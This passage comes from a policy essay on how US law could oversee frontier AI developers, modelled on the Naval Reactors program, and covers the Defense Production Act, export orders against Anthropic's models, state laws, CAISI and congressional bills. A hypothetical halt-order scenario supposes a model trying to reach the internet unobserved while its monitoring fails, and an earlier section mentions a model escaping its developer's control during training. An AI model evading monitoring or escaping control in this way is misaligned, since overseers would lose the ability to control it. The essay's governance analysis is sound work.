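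The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. The department may therefore keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Lin's ruling had also left the department free to choose its suppliers and to end contracts lawfully. After both rulings, the department still can't make its contractors stop dealing with Anthropic.

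The government pushed about as hard as a customer can, but Anthropic still did not accept the term. The department had more success with other companies, and by 1 May it had agreements with eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, to use their AI in classified systems. A large customer can therefore get companies that want its business to accept its terms, and can stop buying from one that refuses. In principle, it could also demand safety conditions on how a company trains its models, as Naval Reactors does with reactor parts, but the department's demand concerned only how it could use the finished product.

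### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to give the President control over industry during the Korean War. The original Act also allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The President therefore can't use the Act to take over a company's data centre or models, and the Supreme Court's 1952 steel mills ruling makes it doubtful that he could do so without another statute authorising it.

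Hegseth appeared to have Title I in mind. Its best-established power lets the President put government orders ahead of others. If the military needed more of Claude's capacity than Anthropic could spare, the President could require the company to serve the military before its other customers. Title I also lets him "require acceptance and performance" of contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about it.

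The law professor Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legal position depends on what the government demands. If it demanded the existing Claude without the usage policy, its lawyers would say that this is the same product on different terms, and that the President may set those terms. Anthropic would answer that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government is asking for a new product, and by default the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was certain to win, but that the Act's broad allocation power slightly favoured the government.

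A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts are wary when officials find sweeping powers in vague statutes, and Anthropic could argue that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, partly because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government's case against Anthropic would be stronger than its case against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly authorises some compulsion.

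Defying such an order can be a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. The question didn't come up in February because, according to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat before it acted against Anthropic.

An AI oversight office might get more use out of Title VII, which includes a power to gather information. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report on their training runs and safety test results. His order is no longer in force, but the statutory power still is. That power covers subpoenas, required reports and inspections of company records and premises, so it resembles the access that Naval Reactors' representatives have at a shipyard. It doesn't include anything like the Director's power to reject a design.

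Most of the Act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times and let it lapse at least twice, most recently in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of the stopgap budget law, would extend it to 11 December. Congress passed the law and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The final text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, has a division with the same title, so it almost certainly includes the new date. Unless Congress acts again, the President will lose these powers within days.

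A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A President can declare a national emergency on his own, which weakens the limit. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. In June one of the bill's supporters tried to attach it to a larger bill, apparently the defense authorization act for 2027, through Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

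### Export controls

The most forceful federal action against an AI model so far came from the Commerce Department. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists and Fable 5 for the public. Three days later the department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check users' nationalities. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

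The Commerce Department gets most of its export powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so Commerce can issue an export order faster than an ordinary regulation, and the order is harder to challenge.

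In practice, an export law took a product off the American market for 18 days. But the law gives Commerce no general authority to tell a company how to make a model safer. A company that could reliably verify its users' nationality could also have kept serving Americans. Analysts who defended the order said it was meant to stop the Chinese government from getting access to Mythos.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle for influence among White House staff, the Treasury Secretary, business leaders and a former presidential adviser on AI, in which the Commerce Secretary apparently mattered less. The government's testing centre seems to have examined the model a few days before the order, but its results had little effect. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, the engineers who do the analysis work for the person who decides.

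### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of three state laws aimed at frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The company must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

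New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but gives a company only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an annual independent audit of each large developer, which neither of the other two states requires.

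California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but the company still writes that framework. A cautious developer could therefore risk more penalties than a careless one that promised little. Naval Reactors writes the standards its contractors have to meet, so they can't lower their obligations by promising less. None of the three states requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

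Congress could override state AI laws. A bipartisan draft bill of mid-2026 would temporarily displace some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The President can't override them by executive order, but his Justice Department can join lawsuits against the states, as it did in xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

### An executive order with no duties for companies

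Like Reagan in 1982, Trump has used an executive order to give the federal government a role in overseeing a powerful technology. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to devise classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

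Developers don't have to take part, and under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. The section leaves powers from other sources in place, so it doesn't guarantee that the government will never block a release. Commerce issued its export order against Anthropic ten days later.

The 1982 order gave the Director powers that the two Secretaries already had, but no Secretary has similar control over AI developers that Trump could reassign. His order also has no remain-in-force clause, so the next President could revoke it.

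### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the federal government's technical work on frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

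CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards so its staff can see what a model can do. This access is valuable, but a company could stop cooperating without breaking any law, and CAISI has no power to delay a release. A company might still hesitate to refuse after the June export order.

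No statute establishes CAISI or sets out its duties. The Commerce Secretary could presumably abolish it, merge it with another office or change its mission again without asking Congress. Congress has barred the Secretary of Energy from doing this to Naval Reactors.

CAISI has little protection, as the events of 2026 show. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a loan, while its British counterpart has almost six times as much. CAISI employs well-regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, but neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to follow their advice.

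The Department of Energy has agreements with AI companies too. In December 2025 it announced collaborations with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as part of an effort to use AI and the department's supercomputers for scientific research. The companies gain a demanding scientific partner, and the department gains access to their models. The agreements don't give the department the control over model development that its contract with Fluor gives it over reactor work.

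### Bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a statutory basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee took up the bill in late June. The centre would get up to $20 million a year and could hire as many as 15 experts, each paid up to the Vice President's salary. Its director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council, a limited version of the access the Naval Reactors Director has to two Secretaries.

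The bill would otherwise keep the office weak. Testing would remain voluntary, and the director could not make or enforce rules. If a company told the centre about an activity, neither the federal government nor a state could use that information to regulate it. This would probably make companies more candid, but it would also stop the office that best understands a danger from passing its evidence to an agency that could act on it. The director would have no fixed term, and the section would expire after five years.

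Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a much stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Neither bill has become law.

### One customer among many

The government's contracts give it much less influence over AI developers than over Fluor Marine Propulsion, which exists to run the naval laboratories. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $100 million a year on average. By May 2026 the company's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, so losing the whole agreement would cost it about 0.2 per cent of its revenue. Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which Lin struck down, was a far greater threat. Anthropic estimated that the government's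 measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

The government's hold over a contractor depends on ownership as much as on money. The government owns the Bettis and Knolls laboratories and could bring in another operator within months. But Anthropic owns Claude, employs the people who train it and gets much of its computing power from private companies such as Amazon and Google. When the Defense Department broke with Anthropic, it could only plan to replace Claude with other companies' models, and it gave itself six months to do so.

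## What each legal feature would do for an AI oversight office

Several writers have suggested that the United States copy Rickover's program for AI. Most of them borrow his methods but omit the law that has kept the program in place since he left.

Two Navy officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, made the most direct proposal, in War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* They wanted a Navy AI organisation under one officer, who would answer to the Chief of Naval Operations and control its structure, its training and who joined it. Its main job would be to get AI-enabled weapons into the fleet, so it would build AI more than regulate it. They also wanted a version of Rickover's double post. They suggested the Defense Department's then-new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in place of the Atomic Energy Commission, with a memorandum of understanding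 between the center and the Navy as a basic charter.

Officials can usually cancel a memorandum as easily as they signed it, and both parties to this one would have worked for the Secretary of Defense. In 2022 the department merged the center into another office, so the Navy organisation would soon have lost its partner. McLemore and Jimenez don't discuss the 1982 order or the statutes, which protect Naval Reactors from that kind of reorganisation.

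Others draw management lessons from Rickover. Hilger (2018), writing about military AI, admired his decision to start with a submarine reactor, the hardest version of the problem, when many people wanted a reactor on land first. ChinaTalk's *Rickover's Lessons* highlights his direct lines to project officers at contractors' sites. An AI oversight office could adopt both practices without a new law, but it could place officers only in companies that agreed to have them.

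Researchers who look for nuclear lessons in regulating AI companies usually turn to the civilian side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works. The main American models for domestic safety rules in the review are the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, and Naval Reactors doesn't appear. The focus on civilian regulators is understandable because power companies and airlines own their equipment, as AI developers do.

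Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes closer to a legal design. She considers a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to allow or forbid the training of larger models and the use of new ones inside the project. She takes the rules on the board's membership largely from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, so she uses the NRC as the model for binding decisions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers a national project but leaves its institutional features for further research.

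*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) is mainly about ownership. It proposes turning the companies' research and product work into something like a national laboratory, running their data centres like public utilities, and bringing researchers' pay into line with the civil service. A national laboratory doesn't have to match civil service pay. The engineers at Bettis work for Fluor, and a company running an AI laboratory could likewise pay more than the civil service, within limits the government approved.

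### Whom each feature binds

| Feature of Naval Reactors | Whom it acts on | What an AI statute would have to say |
|---|---|---|
| One head in two departments | Officials | Which two departments, and which powers each must give the same person |
| Responsibility from research to retirement | Officials | Every stage from planning a training run to deleting the model, with a company's duties at each |
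| Remain-in-force clause | The President and officials | The office's powers in full, so that they don't depend on an executive order |
| Eight-year term | The President and both Secretaries | How long the term lasts, who can end it early and who acts during a vacancy |
| Technical qualification | The officials who appoint the head | Experience in training or testing frontier models, and no financial interest in a developer |
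| Direct access to Secretaries | Officials in between | Access to both Secretaries, with a deadline for a written answer |
| Concurrence in personnel | Officials, and companies through contracts | Which company jobs need the office's approval, and on what grounds it may refuse |
| Exemption from the parent department's rules | Officials, and contractors indirectly | Which rules don't apply, and who writes the replacements |
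| Ownership joined to contract | Companies | Authority and money to buy computers, and government title to the models trained on them |

### One head and the whole life of a model

Holding a post in both departments lets the Director follow a reactor from the one that develops it to the one that uses it. For AI, the obvious pair is Commerce, which has CAISI's testers and administers export controls, and Defense, which is a large customer. Energy could replace Commerce, because it has supercomputers and long experience in directing contractors.

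But some of the worst confusion of 2026 arose inside single departments. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the government and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, restricted the model three days after release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in early June. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few months before. A double post would not have fixed either problem. Congress would have to decide which official in each department makes the decision before it could require one person to hold both posts.

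The Director's listed functions run from research to disposal, which keeps other officials from taking over any stage of a reactor's life. Trump's June order on AI covers a much shorter period, the 30 days before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the danger can start sooner. Someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while the developer is still using the model only internally. A sufficiently capable model might also escape its developer's control during training. She would require approval before training starts, after the main phase of training, before any internal use, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data.

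Retirement is harder to control for a model than for a reactor. A shipyard can send an old reactor compartment away for burial, but a company that deletes a model from one data centre may still have copies in several others. The statute would have to make companies keep a record of every copy and let the office order deletion. If a company had published the weights, the office could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

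### Lasting longer than a President

The remain-in-force clause stops a President from revoking the 1982 order. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting training runs had no such protection, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

But copying the clause would accomplish little now. If Congress wrote that Trump's June order "shall remain in force until changed by law", it would preserve a voluntary testing program and give no company a new duty. The clause worked for Naval Reactors because the 1982 order already contained the powers Congress wanted to keep. For AI, Congress would have to write the powers itself. It should probably let the office update technical details, such as the amount of computing that brings a model under the law. Otherwise each revision would require another Act.

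The eight-year term also constrains officials, and CAISI could use something like it. In April, the White House removed the center's new head after four days. Under a term like the Director's, two Secretaries would have had to agree to that removal. A President who cared enough could still instruct both to agree, and Presidents are likely to care more about AI than about naval reactors. Congress could discourage early removal by requiring the President to send it his reasons, as he now must for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress should also specify who leads the office during a vacancy, which the 1982 order doesn't do. If only the head can order a dangerous training run to stop, the office can't wait six months for the Senate to confirm a new one.

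### Expertise and access

Only someone with experience in naval nuclear propulsion can become Director of Naval Reactors. That requirement works because the program has been training its own candidates for more than 70 years. An AI office would have no candidates of its own at first, and most people with experience training frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies it would oversee.

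A looser requirement could let in the wrong experts. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI specialists, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests looking for candidates at CAISI and at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which test models or study how to control them. Congress could also copy an arrangement used for the nuclear safety board, in which the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose. A rule against owning shares in a developer would be easy to write, but a ban on having worked for one would exclude too many good candidates.

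Direct access lets the Director take a reactor problem past the officials above him. The same right would help CAISI's head, who must go through NIST's management to reach the Commerce Secretary. It would need a time limit for replies, which the Director's right lacks, because an AI fault might need a quick response. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence warnings that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The rule that a warning goes to every recipient at once matters more here than the equipment, because it prevents intermediaries from holding the warning back.

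The Director also has access to the people who run the reactors. An AI company's engineers have no duty to talk to a government official, so Congress would have to require the company to admit the office's staff and let them question employees. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. That would help employees who decide to come forward, but Rickover's representatives sought out information without waiting for anyone to volunteer it.

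### Control over people and rules

Concurrence gives the Director a veto over officers and civil servants who run reactors, and the laboratory contracts extend his influence to company managers. For AI, the important jobs would be those held by people who can start a training run, switch off its safeguards or copy the weights. Each company might have only a few dozen such people.

Congress has already allowed something similar in civilian nuclear power. The NRC examines and licenses individual reactor operators, while the power company decides whom to hire. This would suit an AI office better than the Director's broad discretion, which the head of the office could use to punish employees for their politics. The June export order was a cruder control. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models because of their nationality, regardless of their skill or their role in keeping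 the models safe.

The exemption from Department of Energy rules gives the Director's contractors one main authority on nuclear safety. An AI office in Commerce would gain little from a similar exemption, because Commerce has no comparable set of AI safety directives. Exemption from ordinary federal hiring and pay rules would help it more. But if the office used computers at a Department of Energy laboratory, the department's directives would apply there, and Congress would have to decide which of them the office could replace.

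The draft *Great American AI Act* also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models. Companies might compare this to the naval exemption, because both reduce the number of regulators. The results would be similar only if a federal office had standards at least as demanding as the state laws, because the Director applies his own requirement when he sets aside a DOE directive. Naval Reactors' building project in Idaho shows the risk of exempting an office from independent reviews. An AI statute could keep those reviews even if it dropped other rules.

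### Owning the computers

The combination of ownership and contract is the only listed feature that acts mainly on companies. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) called for publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, and for regulating private AI companies like public utilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* made the smaller proposal of a federally funded research centre that would supply the Commerce Department with experts. The centre could compete with industry for staff, but its contract would give the government no control over models that OpenAI or Google trained elsewhere.

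Besides owning the building and the chips, the government would need a contract that gave it title to the models, the training software and the records of how the company trained the models. Otherwise the contractor could take the weights and the software when it left, and its successor would have only the building and the computers. Even with such a contract, replacing the operator would be harder than at Bettis, because AI researchers have plenty of other job offers and might not stay on under a new company.

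Buying an existing developer would also be very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, before it went public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That is about 400 times what Naval Reactors requested from the Energy Department's budget for 2027. Building a government data centre and hiring a company to run it would cost much less.

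The LessWrong essay *Soft Nationalization* argues that the government may be able to get the control it wants with little or no ownership. This is plausible if officials mainly want to inspect models or restrict exports, but less so if they want to replace a company that won't cooperate.

### A halt order on government computers

Suppose that halfway through a training run, engineers discover a flaw in the software that keeps the model off the internet. The monitoring system also fails to record the model's attempts to get online. The head of the AI oversight office orders the company to halt the run until it has fixed both faults.

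In the first case, the government owns the data centre and a company runs it. The company's contract has the same main clauses as the contracts Bechtel and then Fluor have held to run the naval laboratories, and the contracting officer works for the head of the office.

Hastings-Woodhouse calls the technical process of pausing a single training run "uncomplicated" and says that getting permission takes most of the time. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the company can return to a copy from before the fault and lose mainly time and electricity. She would let even junior engineers call a first halt, through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model and so can't be persuaded by its output. Longer halts would need approval from more senior staff.

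The contracting officer puts the head's instruction in writing. The contract requires the office's approval for all work, so the company would be in breach if it continued, and the government could refuse to pay for the extra computing. The standard safety clause in DOE laboratory contracts also lets a contracting officer stop work without paying the company a higher fee for the delay. If the managers think the flaw is trivial, they can file a claim, but the run stays stopped in the meantime.

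If they refuse to stop, the government can cut the power, because it owns the site. It can demand the removal of the managers responsible and, if that fails, end the contract.

The order lasts "until fixed", and under the approval clause the office decides when that is. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical team to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting), and her board would vote on whether to resume. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A company could probably show that it had repaired an internet filter, but if the fault were in the model's own behaviour, the halt might last a long time.

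An AI contractor might have its own data centres, and the order would not stop it from training a similar model there with the same flawed software, because the contract would cover only the government site. Fluor, by contrast, has no private reactor where it could continue an experiment that the Director had stopped. The government could ask for a clause covering the AI company's other training runs, but a company with good commercial prospects might prefer to lose the contract.

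The halt also doesn't bind the head's superiors. A Secretary who wanted the model by a certain date could press the head to lift the order, and the head would have only the right to object. Congress could make a halt harder to overrule by requiring whoever overrules it to sign a decision, give reasons, and send a copy to the relevant committees.

### The same order on a company's own computers

In the second case, the company owns its computers or rents them from a cloud provider, and sells the government access to finished models. It has signed a voluntary testing agreement like those Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted in May. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases under those agreements. The government's testers find the same flaw, and the head sends the same order.

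The company might well comply, because it has its own reasons to fear a model that can reach the internet unobserved, and two repairs might take only a few days. The order matters when the company disagrees, but in that case it amounts to a request. Before the Commerce Department acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 from the market voluntarily. A company that refused might also stop admitting the testers.

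The purchase contract wouldn't help an AI oversight office much. It covers the service the government buys, not the training of the developer's next model, so the contracting officer can't use the "Changes" clause to stop a training run. The government could cancel the service, but few developers would abandon a major training run to keep a small part of their revenue.

A future contract could require the company to certify that it obeys the office's halt orders in all its training. A false certification might expose the company to triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating the government. This would give the office some influence over companies that want federal business, but a company that doesn't want it could refuse to sign.

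Export controls act faster. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was shutting off both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely basis is the Commerce Department's power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Commerce can use this power when it finds that an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. A faulty internet filter doesn't obviously qualify. Even if it did, the letter could bar only foreign nationals from the work. Losing them might severely disrupt a training run, but American employees could legally continue it.

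The June directive was also a poor example of an order to stop until a fault is fixed. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to guess what to repair. The restriction ended after talks in which Anthropic promised to give the government future models to test before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a standard too vague for an engineer to turn into a test for restarting a training run.

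A more drastic option is the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use his power over materials and facilities to reserve so much computing for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She acknowledges that this is contested, especially without the support of Congress or the courts. It would also go far beyond what an office needs to get one filter repaired.

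To make the order binding, Congress would have to give the office power over anyone who trains a model above a set size, whether or not they sell to the government. A suitable precedent is the NRC's power to issue a reactor's owner an order that takes effect at once if safety requires it. The owner can ask for a hearing afterwards. An AI statute would also need daily fines and a way to get a quick court order. Congress could make the company prove that it had fixed the fault. Otherwise, the office might have to prove that the run was still dangerous, using evidence the company held. One work in Hatz's review takes a similar principle from nuclear regulation and proposes that developers show they keep certain risks below set limits.

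At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts part of this. It said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". But deployment means releasing a finished model, and Anthropic didn't mention halting a model in training.

The statute should also cover cloud providers, since they can cut off a customer who ignores a halt order. They already have some influence over developers. Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5, and The Cairo Review predicts that cloud providers will become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. A developer could still try to move its training abroad, so Congress would have to extend the duty to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and keep control of chip exports.

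With all these powers, the office would be in roughly the Director's position at Electric Boat. It could stop the work and refuse to let it resume, but it couldn't bring in another company to fix the model, because the developer would own it and employ the people who understand it.

### Objections to copying Naval Reactors

An office that built AI would also judge whether its own work was safe. In the 1954 framework, private companies developed nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Interest (2025) credits this framework with letting the country innovate safely. But the Commission had a similar conflict of interest, which contributed to its abolition.

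The objection applies mainly to the first case, where the office directs the training of models. In the second case the office builds nothing, although it might still go easy on a company whose models the military wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a partial answer for the first case. She would have one team estimate the risks and others decide what to do about them, so that the estimators had no stake in the schedule. A 1983 National Research Council report, mostly about hazardous chemicals, also recommended keeping the two tasks distinct. It did not recommend separate staffs, because they might not talk to each other enough. Her risk team would still belong to the project, so Congress would also need an outside reviewer with access to secret work, such as a version of the nuclear safety board.

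AI also changes much faster than reactors. If Congress had created the office in December 2018, its first head would be leaving about now. They would have started before OpenAI released GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Someone chosen for their knowledge of the field in 2018 could easily have been out of date by 2023.

A head with a long term could still change the rules as often as the evidence changes, and hire people who know the latest methods. A framework published in August by ARI, an AI policy group, would have developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and report material changes within four business days. An office with that information could keep up better than one that reviewed its standards every few years. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to govern advanced AI will take years, which is a reason to keep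 experienced people in place. Congress could also choose a five-year term, which would still be longer than a single presidential term. None of this would help much if the head misjudged where the technology was going and both Secretaries were content to leave the mistake alone.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that licensing and central review would discourage new companies and eventually lead to a regulated monopoly. Congress could reduce this danger by covering only the largest training runs, which few companies can afford. But training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the office would later have to choose between covering many more companies and letting dangerous models go unexamined.

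The hardest objection to answer is that the office would concentrate power. The Director's control of reactors gives him very little influence over the rest of the country, but the head of an AI office might have early access to systems that could break into computer networks or help run a surveillance program. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns that leaders in a national AI project could claim strategic reasons to keep access to its models for themselves and to be less transparent, which would make it easier to amass power. They could point to Naval Reactors, which has classified standards and a single head, as a precedent.

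Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others, though she says the wider problem of concentrated power is beyond her report. Congress could also bar the office from using the models it examines for anything except testing. A power to stop work is safer than a power to direct it, but officials can still abuse a power to stop work. A federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and an official with the same motive could use a halt order to do it again. The statute should therefore require written technical reasons for every halt and allow a fast appeal to a court that can read classified evidence. These limits work only if Congress and the courts are willing to enforce them against an administration that may have the most capable AI in the world, and Naval Reactors' history offers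 no test of whether they would be.

### A project owned by several states

If several countries owned an AI project together, no single nation's executive order or statute could bind them all. Congress could instruct American officials and regulate companies within its reach, but it couldn't stop the British or Japanese government from appointing a rival head or withdrawing its computers. The members would need a treaty to set how the head is chosen, how long the term lasts and who must agree to end it. The rule that two Secretaries must agree to remove the Director could become a rule that several governments must agree. Each member would also have to pass a law making the head's halt orders binding on its own companies, and the host country would have to give up some of its usual authority over the site. Countries already run CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, under a treaty,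 but they don't expect its results to decide who is militarily dominant. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. It would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead and rejected it, as Hatz recounts.
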